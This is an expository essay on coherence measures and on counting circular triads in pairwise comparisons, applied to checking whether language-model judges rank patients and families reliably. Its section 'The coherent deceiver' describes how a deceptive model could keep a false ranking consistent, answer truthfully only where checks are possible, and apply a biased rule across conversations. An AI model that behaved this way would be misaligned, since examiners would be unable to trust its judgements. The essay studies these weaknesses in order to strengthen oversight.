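- The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji's measure: P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects and two witnesses both name Steve. The overlap is 1, the maximum, and Shogenji's measure is 10. If both witnesses say only that it was Steve, Martin or David, the overlap is still 1, but Shogenji's measure falls to about 3.3 because the agreement is less striking.

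Olsson found counterexamples to both measures. For the overlap measure, suppose that in one case two people report that a die came up one, and in another 99 people report a one and a hundredth reports a one or a two. The overlap is lower in the second case, but anyone would trust the hundred more. Shogenji's measure gives two logical truths a score of just 1, lower than any agreement on an uncertain claim, although logical truths cannot be false.

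In 2003 Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that no measure of coherence, however clever, can succeed in every case. An example with invented numbers shows how such a proof works. S and T are sets of three claims. Each set has a 10% chance beforehand that all its claims are true, but the sets differ in the ways they might be false. Strong sources report a false claim a tenth as often as a true one, and weak sources half as often.

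| Set | All true | One false | Two false | All false | All true, given strong sources | All true, given weak sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% | 85% | 30% |
| T | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 82% | 32% |

Strong sources seldom make more than one false claim, so the main danger is a single error, which is less common in S. Weak sources make two errors fairly often, and S has many more cases of that kind. A measure of coherence depends only on the claims, not on the sources, so it must rank S and T the same way in both columns, and that ranking will be wrong in one of them.

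Olsson's own theorem, in his book *Against Coherence* (2005), needs only two witnesses who agree completely. The examiner can be unsure how reliable they are and learn about it from their reports. In an invented example, each witness is either reliable and names the culprit, or unreliable and names a suspect at random. If each has a 10% chance of being reliable and they agree, they are right with probability 0.60 when there are two suspects and 0.33 when there are ten. If each has a 50% chance of being reliable, the probability is instead higher with ten suspects (0.93) than with two (0.90). With ten suspects, the one they name was less likely to be guilty at the start, but unreliable witnesses are also less likely to agree by chance, so agreement is better evidence that the witnesses are reliable. Which effect is larger depends on how much the examiner trusted them at first. A coherence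 measure that gives the two agreements different scores must therefore sometimes give the higher score to the less probable one.

In a review of the book, Huemer (2006), in *Against Coherence*, identifies four assumptions behind Olsson's result:

- Each source has some credibility of its own.
- The sources are conditionally independent.
- Coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations.
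- "Other things being equal" means holding fixed only those factors that can vary independently of coherence.

Most coherentists would accept the two assumptions about the sources. Huemer attacks the others. He would revise the last one to also hold fixed the prior probability of each individual claim, since coherence does not determine it. With this change, Shogenji's measure seems to avoid the problem. S and T in the table above fail Huemer's test because the prior probabilities of their individual claims add up to 1.2 in S and only 0.9 in T. For sets of three claims with equally reliable sources, matching the individual probabilities as well as the joint one stops the order from flipping. But Shogenji's measure is computed from these same probabilities, so it then gives both sets the same score. The Stanford entry warns that the more one holds fixed, the closer the claim that coherence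 indicates truth comes to being trivial.

Bovens and Hartmann gave up a complete ranking. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* they count one set as at least as coherent as another only if it boosts confidence at least as well at every level of reliability, which leaves pairs like S and T unranked. Others accept the theorems and ask how often coherence misleads. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, described in the Stanford entry, the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most cases for almost all the established measures. An examiner can therefore still use coherence as a clue, although the theorems rule out a guarantee that the more coherent set is more probable.

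### Many answers from one model

The remaining assumption is that coherence depends on the claims alone. Huemer's objection to it applies directly to language models. Agreement between two independent witnesses is impressive, but one witness saying the same thing twice is not, even though the claims are identical in both cases. Checking a model against itself is like questioning a single witness repeatedly, so the person checking has to ask how far the model's answers resemble independent reports.

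A model's answers within one conversation are hardly independent. The model generates each answer from input that includes its earlier ones, so it can repeat what they say, as a witness can copy another's testimony. Olsson raised a similar doubt about human memory. As Huemer explains it, a person who remembers one thing, rightly or wrongly, is more likely to remember others that fit. An examiner can at least keep earlier answers from influencing later ones by asking each question in a new conversation.

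The weights and the training data remain the same, however, and a misconception in the data can affect every conversation. Suppose again that a question has ten possible answers and the model is right 30% of the time, but that the errors all fall on one tempting wrong answer instead of spreading over nine, and that the examiner cannot identify it. Two answers are then both right 9% of the time and both wrong in the same way 49% of the time. If they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.09 / 0.58, or about 0.16, compared with 0.30 for a single answer, so agreement is evidence of error in this case.

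Real models presumably fall between this case and the independent witnesses. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, most wrong answers produced no contradiction, which suggests that the dependence is substantial. Asking a different model helps only to the extent that its errors differ, which researchers can measure on questions with known answers.

Checking answers to different but related questions is better than repeating the same question, though less so than one might expect. Suppose a judge compares each pair among three patients whose true order is unknown, and each comparison has an independent 0.7 probability of being right. The three answers form a cycle 21% of the time. When they don't, the probability that all three are right rises from 0.34 to 0.43, so a consistent ranking is still more likely to be wrong than right.

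The gain also goes to only one of the comparisons. If the judge ranked X over Y over Z, the probability that X exceeds Z rises from 0.70 to 0.81, because the judge's other two answers jointly imply it. The probability that X exceeds Y stays at exactly 0.70, because the other two answers place both X and Y above Z and don't indicate which of them is higher. The same goes for Y and Z, which both fall below X. So even under ideal conditions, passing this check doesn't make the comparisons between neighbours in the ranking any more likely to be correct.

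The conditions may not be ideal. If the judge reads every answer off a ranking or a set of scores that it has already formed, its answers cannot form a circle, so the absence of one raises none of the probabilities. Coherence also cannot supply the credibility that Lewis required. If a judge is no more accurate than chance, passing the check does not make its answers more likely to be true, and a judge that reverses the true order throughout will pass every time.

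### The coherent deceiver

So far the witnesses have made honest mistakes. If a witness may be lying, the reasoning behind cross-examination gives a further argument for consistency checks. A truthful witness only has to remember what happened, which is consistent, while a liar has to invent answers and keep track of everything they imply. A long series of unexpected questions should therefore eventually produce a contradiction. The task is harder still for several liars who have not conferred. Roche (2010) notes in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* that it would be rather surprising if they all happened to accuse the same person.

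The absence of contradiction is stronger evidence of honesty when liars are more likely to contradict themselves. If a witness is as likely to be honest as not, and honest witnesses get through questioning without a contradiction 95% of the time while careless liars do so 20% of the time, a witness who gets through is honest with probability 0.83. If liars also get through 95% of the time, the probability stays at 0.50. If liars still get through 95% of the time but honest witnesses are forgetful and do so only 70% of the time, getting through lowers the probability to 0.42. Something like this could happen with models, since an honest model that makes random errors will sometimes contradict itself, while a deceptive one that works from a prepared story need not.

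A false comparison may also be much easier to maintain than a false alibi, which has to fit with train tickets, phone records, the weather and the accounts of people who were supposedly there. If a model swaps two neighbours in its ranking of ten patients, only one of the 45 comparisons changes, and all 45 remain consistent with one another. Questions about the order alone therefore can't expose the swap. Questions that connect the ranking to other matters, such as each patient's blood pressure or chance of surviving the night, are more likely to expose it, provided that the examiner knows how those matters should relate to the ranking.

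Interrogators often keep suspects apart so that they cannot coordinate their stories. Questioning a model in separate conversations is the equivalent, but it is a weaker safeguard. Human liars have to agree on a story beforehand if they want to tell the same one, whereas two copies of a model have the same weights, so a false story that one tends to produce is likely to come from the other too. Random variation between conversations will expose some of these stories, but it is unlikely to expose one that follows from a simple rule, such as always rating a certain hospital's patients as less urgent than they are.

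BonJour considered an extreme version of this liar, the evil demon of philosophy, who feeds a person false but perfectly coherent experiences. He conceded that coherent experience is at least as likely if such a demon exists as it is in a normal world. Coherence is therefore not evidence against the demon, and the case against it has to rest on how likely the demon was in the first place. BonJour argued that it was very unlikely, because a demon could want many things, and making a world appear orderly and stable is an oddly specific choice. Hauptli quotes a reply by the philosopher William Alston, who thought it would be "child's play" to add a reason for that choice to the story.

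A model that wants a false answer believed has an obvious motive to keep it consistent with its other answers, and training that rewards consistency may produce the same behaviour without any such motive. BonJour's defence is therefore weaker for models than for the demon. The probability of deception has to be judged from other evidence, such as how the model was trained and how it behaves on questions the examiner can check. But a capable liar can answer truthfully wherever someone might check and, for the rest, choose a false story that fits those truths. The more answers the examiner can check, and the more closely they are connected to the ones nobody can check, the fewer such stories there are.

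## Counting circular comparisons

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a method for counting the contradictions in a set of comparisons. One of their examples was a dog choosing among six foods, two at a time. The method works equally well for a language model comparing patients, because it needs only a record of which item won each comparison.

### From wins to circles

The record has to form a tournament, a complete set of comparisons in which every pair of items has one winner, so a knockout competition does not qualify. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. A circular triad is a group of three items in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A hundred items contain 161,700 groups of three, but counting the circular triads does not require inspecting each group.

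If three items are in a coherent order, exactly one of them beats both of the others. In a circle each item wins once, so none does. It is therefore enough to count wins. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. An item with s wins beats both of the others in C(s, 2) groups, one for each pair of items that it beat. Adding these up over all items gives the number of coherent groups, and the rest are circular:

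T = C(n, 3) − Σ C(sᵢ, 2)

There is no need to count longer circles separately, because in a tournament each of them contains a circular triad. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a circular triad. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

The number of circles is largest when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. The maximum, T_max, is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. Kendall and Babington Smith used it to define the coefficient of consistency, written ζ (zeta):

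ζ = 1 − T/T_max

It is 1 when a tournament has no circular triads and 0 when it has as many as possible. Here is the calculation for five patients. One patient "beats" another if the judge (the person or model making the comparisons) called that patient more urgent.

| Patient | Beats | Wins (s) | C(s, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | 4 | 6 |
| B | C, D | 2 | 1 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
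| E | B | 1 | 0 |

Five patients make ten groups of three. The last column adds up to 8, so two groups are circular. Five patients can produce at most five circular groups, so ζ = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

All of this assumes that the judge always picks a winner. If a tie means equality, answers can contradict each other without forming a circle, as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends the count to such cases. Among four items, at most two of the four groups of three can be inconsistent without ties, but all four can be with ties, so the formula for ζ needs a new maximum.

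### How many false claims the circles prove

In the example, one circle runs through B, C and E and the other through B, D and E. Both include E's win over B. If we reverse that result, both circles disappear and the order is A, B, C, D, E. The two circles therefore prove only that the judge made at least one error, and the comparison of E and B may still have been correct. If the true order is A, E, B, C, D, the judge was right about E and B but wrong to put C and D above E.

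Reversing a single comparison in a perfect order creates one circle for each item that stands between the two items compared. With ten items, reversing only the comparison between the first and the last creates eight circles and lowers ζ to 0.8, while reversing only a comparison between neighbours creates none. T therefore combines the number of errors with their size.

A better measure of how much a set of comparisons proves is the smallest number one must reverse to get a perfect order. Mass et al. (1995) call this number Slater's i, after a proposal from 1961. In graph theory, a smallest set of comparisons to reverse is called a minimum feedback arc set. If a true order exists, reversing every false claim produces it, so there must be at least as many false claims as this minimum.

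The dog's choices illustrate the difference between the two counts. Software documentation from the University of Tübingen reproduces them and reports five circular triads out of a possible eight, for a ζ of 0.375. Four of the five triads include the choice of apple over meat. Apart from that choice, meat beat every food and apple lost to every food. The fifth triad is biscuit over pear, pear over cheese and cheese over biscuit. Reversing two choices is therefore enough to produce a consistent ranking. The dog's choices are preferences and can't be false, but if someone judging urgency had produced the same record, at least two of the judgments would have to be wrong.

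This lower bound can never exceed half of the comparisons, even if the judge gets all of them wrong. Each comparison agrees with either a given order or its reverse, so one of those two orders agrees with at least half of the comparisons. Erdős and Moon (1965), in *On Sets of Consistent Arcs in a Tournament*, proved a slightly stronger version. With ten items, some order always agrees with at least 25 of the 45 comparisons, so contradictions can prove at most 20 of them false. They also proved that when there are many items, some sets of comparisons have no order that agrees with much more than half of them.

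Several orders may also tie for the fewest reversals. A circle of three patients can be resolved by reversing any one of its three comparisons, and each reversal puts a different patient first. Pokharel and colleagues consider this a matter of fairness, because a patient's place in the queue then depends on an arbitrary choice of which comparison to reverse.

A computer can easily find the fewest reversals for ten items by trying every order, but no known method is fast for every large tournament. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, showed that the problem becomes easier if each comparison is wrong independently with a probability below one half. The order with the fewest reversals is then also the most likely to be true, because each extra reversal requires another error, and errors are less likely than correct answers. The paper also proved that very probably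 no item in this order is further from its true place than a distance that grows with the logarithm of the number of items.

Their algorithm was a proof of principle. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) reports that the known bound on its running time is a power of n with an exponent above 100,000. Geissmann and colleagues found a fast method that gets equally close to the true order if the probability of an error is below one quarter. They also proved that no method can reliably get closer, up to a constant factor, when the judge repeats the same mistake every time a question is repeated.

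### Errors that leave no circle

Suppose that the true order is A, B, C and that the judge gets each comparison wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The three answers form a circle in two cases:

- Only the comparison of A with C is wrong. The probability is e(1 − e)².
- Only the comparison of A with C is right. The probability is e²(1 − e).

Together these give

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e) × [(1 − e) + e] = e(1 − e)

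If a judge is wrong 10% of the time, 9% of the groups are circular. But the judge gets all three comparisons right in only 0.9³ = 73% of groups, so 27% contain at least one error, and two-thirds of those are not circular. Most of these contain a single mistake about neighbours, such as putting B above A, which gives the coherent order B, A, C.

| Chance that a comparison is wrong (e) | Circular groups | Groups with at least one error | ζ in a large tournament |
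|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 27% | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 21% | 66% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 87.5% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 21% | 97% | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 99.9% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 1 |

The last column follows from a result in Pokharel and colleagues. As n grows, the maximum number of circles approaches a quarter of all groups, so if a share r of the groups is circular, ζ approaches 1 − 4r. With r = e(1 − e), this equals (1 − 2e)². Under this model, a judge who is right 90% of the time has a ζ of 0.64, as does one who is right 10% of the time, so ζ isn't the share of correct answers.

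The model is a simplification, since real judges make more mistakes about items that are close together.

### The reversed judge

The table is symmetrical because reversing every answer in a tournament reverses the direction of each circle without creating or removing any. This is true whatever the pattern of errors, so any measure that depends only on the number of circles must give the same score to a judge and to one who gives all the opposite answers. A judge with e = 0.9 makes, on average, 40.5 false claims and 4.5 true ones about ten items. Reversing the true ones would produce a perfectly consistent order, but it would be the true order upside down. Choosing the order that requires the fewest reversals makes matters worse here, because it is the least likely order for a judge who is usually wrong.

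A judge can end up in this position without meaning to deceive. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) describes people who consistently give wrong labels because they have misunderstood the task. On the Emergency Severity Index, level 1 is the most urgent. A model that treated higher numbers as more urgent could rank patients in almost exactly the reverse order with very few contradictions.

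A few checked comparisons, whose true answers the examiner knows independently of the judge, can settle the matter. Under the model above, a circular share of r leaves two possible error rates:

e = (1 ± √(1 − 4r)) / 2

If 9% of the groups are circular, e is either 0.1 or 0.9. Suppose both seem equally likely at first. A judge with e = 0.1 is nine times as likely to get a checked comparison right as a judge with e = 0.9, so each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of e = 0.1 by nine, and each wrong answer divides them by nine. Three right answers in a row bring the odds to 729 to 1. If e turns out to be 0.9, the examiner can flip all the judge's answers, and about 90% of them will then be right.

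A judge that is close to guessing needs more checks. If e is either 0.4 or 0.6, each right answer multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 then takes about 60 checks on average, compared with fewer than four when e is either 0.1 or 0.9.

People who pay crowds of workers to label data call such questions a "gold set." *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) instead uses a small number of the researchers' judgements, which may be wrong. Imperfect checks also work here, but it takes more of them. If an examiner is right 80% of the time and a judge's e is either 0.1 or 0.9, agreements must outnumber disagreements by five to reach odds of 99 to 1, compared with three for a perfect examiner.

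The examiner's choice of pairs to check also matters. Someone who answers from a random ranking will sometimes correctly put A above B and B above C, and will then automatically get A over C right too. *Algorithmic Contract Design for Crowdsourced Ranking* (2023) avoids this by using pairs that share no items, so a random ranking has an independent one-half chance of getting each pair right. The number of checks then needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of judges. If 500 judges answer at random, giving each judge 16 such checks leaves less than a 1% chance that any judge gets them all right. For 5,000 such judges, 19 checks each are enough.

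All of these odds depend on errors being random, but a biased judge can make systematic errors without creating any circles. Suppose ten patients come from two hospitals, five from each. Ranked by true urgency, they alternate between the hospitals, and the most urgent is from the first. A judge ranks each hospital's patients correctly but puts everyone from the second hospital above everyone from the first. There are no circles, so under the model e must be 0 or 1. If the examiner checks one comparison at random, there is a two-thirds chance that it's right, and the examiner would then conclude that all 45 are right when 15 are wrong. Ten random checks would include at least one error 99% of the time, and a mixture of right and wrong answers would show that the model doesn't fit. It's therefore worth making more checks than the odds alone seem to require.

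### What random answers would produce

A judge who flips a coin for every comparison makes a quarter of all groups of three circular on average. With six items, that is five circles, the same number the dog produced. Coin flips would produce five or fewer about half the time.

The same value of ζ means different things in tournaments of different sizes, because random answers give an average ζ of 0.5 with five items, 0.25 with ten and about 0.03 with a hundred. The five patients' ζ of 0.6 is therefore hardly better than chance. Even a perfect order of five items comes up at random 12% of the time, so no result with five items could be very convincing.

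Iida's *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix* lists how few circles a judge must produce for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The last column below gives the largest number for which random answers would produce that many circles or fewer at most about 5% of the time.

| Items | Groups of three | Average number of circles from random answers | Maximum | Largest number unlikely by chance |
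|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 35 | 8.75 | 14 | 3 |
| 8 | 56 | 14 | 20 | 7 |
| 9 | 84 | 21 | 30 | 13 |

With ten items, random answers form a perfect order with probability 10!/2⁴⁵, or about once in ten million attempts. A judge who produces one is almost certainly not answering at random, but may be ordering the patients by something other than urgency. Ranking them alphabetically would also produce a perfect order. Language models have irrelevant preferences of this kind. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, found that several models tend to choose larger numbers and names that begin with a vowel.

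Kendall and Babington Smith, as Iida reports, gave three explanations besides a poor judge for a number of circles no lower than chance would produce: the items may differ by too little for the judge to notice, the property may not lie on a single scale, or several effects may be at work at once. Food scientists who run tasting panels usually assume that the samples have a true order and use the test to assess the taster, whereas Iida assumes a competent judge and uses it to find out whether the items have an order. Which assumption is right can't be determined from the count.

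With enough items, the pattern of answers can reveal even a slight departure from guessing. Geissmann and colleagues cite a proof by Kunisky and others that the smallest detectable advantage over a coin flip shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/4), where n is the number of items. With sixteen times as many items, an advantage one-eighth as large can be detected. Counting triads may not be the best way to find such patterns, though. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) adapted the Kendall and Babington Smith test to numerical comparisons and found in simulations that it often missed contradictions, while a test that pooled all the comparisons detected them much more often.

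### Missing comparisons

Comparing every pair of 500 patients takes 124,750 questions, so Pokharel and colleagues asked about a random 40% of the pairs. A group of three is complete only if all three of its pairs are in the sample, which happens with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. This leaves about 1.3 million complete groups, and the share of them that is circular is an unbiased estimate of the share in the full tournament. Multiplying that share by C(n, 3) gives an estimate of T, which in turn gives an estimate of ζ.

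In a simulation with 30 items and a true ζ of about 0.86, Pokharel and colleagues found that the estimates were right on average even with only 20% of the pairs. The estimates varied more from sample to sample, which isn't surprising because a sample that small contains only about 32 complete groups.

The estimate is valid only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the judge's answers. Many sorting programs break this condition to save time. Merge sort, for example, skips every comparison that earlier answers already imply, so it can never reveal a circle.

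Examiners can also estimate how two items rank when nobody compared them directly. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, analyses a taste test of four versions of a product in which the tasters never compared the third with the fourth. Bradley gives each version a worth w and assumes that version i beats version j with probability wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ). The worths that best fit the 372 recorded choices are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. The third version should therefore beat the fourth about 62% of the time, judging by how each did against the first two. This method only works if the comparisons connect all the items. If nobody had compared either of the first two versions with either of the last two, the choices could not determine the worth of one pair relative to the other.

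Bradley also tested whether a single set of worths could explain the data, and for this taste test it could. In tests where it could not, Bradley often found that one product had a characteristic the others lacked, which the tasters might have been responding to.

### Separating the ranking from the circles

Many judges can say by how much one item exceeds another, which allows a more detailed analysis. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method, now known as HodgeRank, that splits a set of comparisons into a part that fits a ranking and a cyclic part. It gives each item a score, chosen so that the differences between scores match the judge's answers with the smallest sum of squared errors. The cyclic part is what remains after subtracting those differences from the answers.

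Suppose a judge rates A above B by 3 points, B above C by 2, and A above C by 2. These ratings contain no circular triad, but they are inconsistent because the first two imply that A is above C by 5. The best-fitting scores spread this 3-point discrepancy evenly over the three comparisons.

| Comparison | Judge's answer | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B above C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
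| A above C | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The ranking part is coherent, since 2 + 1 = 3. In the cyclic part A is above B by 1, B is above C by 1, and C is above A by 1. The squares of the judge's answers add up to 17, of which 14 belong to the ranking part and 3 to the cyclic part, so about 18% of the total is cyclic.

Finding these scores is a standard calculation and much easier than finding the fewest reversals. If the judge has compared every pair and all comparisons have equal weight, an item's score is its total margin over the other items divided by n. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the cyclic part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. It measures only how well the ranking fits the judge's answers, so it stays the same if the judge reverses every answer and all the scores change sign.

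If each win in a set of yes-or-no answers counts as 1 point, even a perfect order has a cyclic part. With three items, A is above B by 1, B is above C by 1, and A is above C by 1, although the first two answers imply a difference of 2. About 11% of the total is then cyclic, and the share approaches one-third as the number of items grows. A ζ near 1 therefore doesn't mean that the cyclic part is negligible under this scoring, contrary to what Pokharel and colleagues write. Counting circular triads gives a cleaner result for yes-or-no answers.

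HodgeRank has a clear advantage when comparisons are missing, because it also finds circles that no group of three reveals. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six items in which every fully compared group of three is consistent, but the comparisons from A to B, B to C and so on back to A are not. An estimate of ζ would miss this circle. They therefore split the cyclic part further, into contradictions within groups of three and contradictions that appear only around longer loops. If nearly all of it lies within groups of three, they suggest trusting the ranking on a coarse scale, such as the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th items, but not the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th.

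Contradictions of the longer kind are impossible if the judge has compared every pair, and unlikely if only a few pairs are missing. In the Netflix film ratings that Jiang and colleagues discuss, customers had left more than 99% of the possible ratings blank, yet for all but 0.22% of the pairs of films, at least one customer had rated both.

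## Whether circular answers mark an inaccurate judge

People usually count a judge's circular triads to estimate how often the judge is right. The formula r = e(1 − e), which relates the rate of circular triads r to the error rate e in a simple model, assumes that every comparison is equally likely to be wrong. But a triage nurse who never mistakes a sprained ankle for a heart attack may well misjudge which of two sprained ankles is more urgent. When errors depend on the items being compared, a high count of circular triads may reflect a hard set of items as much as a poor judge.

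### Close pairs and far pairs

The usual model of this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item i a strength θᵢ, and the probability that the judge puts i above j depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(i above j) = 1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ))

This is the formula Bradley used for the taste test, with each worth w written as exp(θ). In a close pair the gap is small and the answer is nearly a coin flip. In a far pair the gap is large and the judge is almost always right, assuming that the strengths follow the true order. For three evenly spaced items the model gives these figures:

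| Gap between neighbours | Errors on neighbours | Errors on top against bottom | Circular triads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 27% | 12% | 13% |
| 2 | 12% | 2% | 3% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

So the same judge can look erratic on one set of patients and almost perfectly consistent on another.

Adding items can also make a judge look better than it is. Pokharel and colleagues proved that if items are evenly spaced and the gap stays fixed as more are added, the expected number of circular triads grows only in proportion to the number of items n, while the number of groups of three grows with n³. The coefficient of consistency ζ therefore approaches 1 however badly the judge does on neighbours. In their 30-item simulation, ζ was about 0.86, although the judge got 43% of the comparisons between neighbours wrong. It got 5% wrong on items ten places apart.

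They then looked for this pattern in the real patients and households. The share of circular triads stayed about the same as the number of cases grew, and they concluded that the language models' errors don't depend on the gap in the way the model assumes. This conclusion doesn't follow, because their smaller sets were random samples of the larger ones, and a random sample has on average the same mix of close and far cases as the whole. The expected share of circular triads is therefore the same at every size, whatever causes the errors.

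However, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that language models judging chatbot answers broke transitivity more often when the answers were close in quality. As a result, a leaderboard that compares every chatbot with one baseline can produce a different ranking if the baseline changes. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues compared every pair and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. They also tried six prompt templates, which according to *ELSPR* (2025) helped only a little. That would be expected if close pairs are the main cause, because better instructions don't make two equally good answers easier to tell apart.

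### Which item comes first

A preference for the first item shown can create or hide circles, depending on the order in which items are presented. Suppose three patients are so similar that the judge always picks whichever it reads about first. If the examiner asks about A and B, then B and C, then C and A, the answers form a circle. If the examiner always names the patients in alphabetical order, the same judge puts A above B, B above C and A above C. With a hundred patients, it would produce a perfect alphabetical ranking and a ζ of 1 without considering any patient's condition. An examiner who counts circles should therefore at least randomise the order within each pair.

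Order effects are large in small models. Feng, Wang and colleagues, in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, showed three models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts were incompatible for 76% of pairs with Llama3-8B, 44% with Qwen3-4B and 25% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) reports strong order effects in every model tested, so it calculates transitivity separately for each order.

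Presentation order can also determine which circles appear. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Llama 4 chose between situations that violated different moral principles. At one level of severity, its choices fitted a single ranking of seven principles in one order but contained a circle in the other. At another level, each order produced a different circle. Someone who tested only one order might have mistaken an effect of that order for evidence about the model's values.

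### Ties

A common precaution is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders and to record a tie if the verdicts disagree. This removes many circles but can produce the contradictions with ties described earlier, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. These answers can all be correct if a tie means "too close to call" rather than "exactly equal". For example, if texts A, B and C have clarity scores of 3, 2 and 1, a judge that notices a difference of two points but not of one would give these answers.

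Most of the violations that researchers report may come from ties rather than circles. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) cites *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which traced 85–90% of transitivity violations to ties. When a study reports a share of "non-transitive" triads, it is therefore worth checking whether any of them are circles.

### Judgements that mix criteria

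Circles can come from a consistent way of choosing as well as from random hesitation between similar items. Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) describes a psychology experiment with a series of gambles, each offering a slightly smaller prize than the one before and a slightly better chance of winning it. Some participants tended to choose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the series, because the chances looked about the same. When they compared the two ends of the series, they chose the likelier win, because the difference in chances was too big to ignore. Their choices formed a circle, and repeating the questions would not have averaged it away. Tversky had selected these participants because they showed signs of this pattern in an earlier session.

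The same habit can produce circular answers when the question has a true answer. Suppose a judge is asked which of two essays is clearer. When their clarity differs by only one point, it overlooks the difference and picks the longer essay.

| Essay | True clarity | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 900 |
| B | 2 | 700 |
| C | 3 | 500 |

A judge whose answers form a circle can be more accurate than one whose answers are coherent. Suppose the correct ranking, from best to worst, is C, B, A. One judge puts A above B and B above C because of their length, but correctly puts C above A because C is clearer. Its answers form a circle, and one of the three is right. A second judge goes by length alone and also puts A above C. Its ranking is coherent, but all three answers are wrong.

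In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young looked for mixtures of orderings in factual questions as well as in the moral dilemmas described earlier. Seven models repeatedly compared 50 US cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life, with several wordings and both orders. The test was stricter than counting circular answers. If a judge puts A above B and B above C at least half the time each, it should put A above C at least as often as the larger of those two shares. Any judge that adds independent random noise to one fixed score per item obeys this rule, and so does the Bradley–Terry model. The language models broke it more often than chance would explain in nearly every case, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

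The violations clustered around particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B answered as if it switched between several rankings of the cities. Denver, the country's 19th largest city, was third in two of these rankings, which had a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the ranking with the most weight. Of the groups of three that included Denver, 13.8% broke the rule, compared with 5.7% on average, so an examiner without census figures could have worked out that the model's answers about Denver were unreliable. But this was possible only because Denver's position varied. If the model had always put Denver third, that error would not have caused any violations.

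Four models seemed to switch between rankings of the half-lives, and three kept to one. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the four had partial knowledge and that models without it settled on a single uninformative ranking. If this conjecture is right, a model that starts to learn about isotopes could become less coherent before becoming more coherent.

Models can also give coherent answers to questions that have no correct answer. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) asked eight language models which of two films they preferred, drawing the pairs from a set of 200. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of the triads were circular, depending on the model. Coin flips would have produced 25%, and Bradley–Terry models fitted to the same comparisons predicted 16–20%. The language models seem to have applied a fairly consistent standard that favoured critical acclaim,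 since they chose acclaimed but little-seen films over unacclaimed hits in 66–88% of cases.

When Jee and Shaw asked four of the models which film they would recommend to a general audience, the new rankings correlated with the earlier ones at only about 0.3. Rankings from three different ways of asking about preference correlated with each other at about 0.85. So if an examiner wants to know what the public would enjoy but words the question badly, they can't tell from a low number of circular answers that the model is answering a different question.

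Fixing the criteria in advance reduces contradictions. Feng and colleagues had a model write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. Conflicts between its verdicts in the two presentation orders fell by 16%, whereas raising reasoning effort from low to high reduced them by only about 3%. This suggests that the model had been changing its criteria from pair to pair. But fixed criteria would make a judge more coherent even if they were bad, so the improvement is not yet evidence of better judgement.

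### Circles and accuracy in simulations and tests

In simulations by Pokharel and colleagues, rankings were more accurate when ζ was higher. They used the Bradley–Terry model to generate tournaments of 20, 50 and 100 items with a known order, then ranked the items from each tournament and compared the ranking with the known order. At the same ζ, larger tournaments gave more accurate rankings because each item took part in more comparisons.

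The simulation's design made any other result unlikely. A single number, the gap between neighbours, set both the error rate and the number of circles, and the simulated judges always worked from the true order. None was biased, reversed the order or used the wrong criterion.

On the real cases, Pokharel and colleagues report ζ and stability but no measure of accuracy. Stability here is the rank correlation between two separately produced rankings, calculated as the share of pairs they order the same way minus the share they order oppositely.

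| Model | ζ, families needing housing | Stability, families | ζ, emergency patients | Stability, emergency patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Qwen | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

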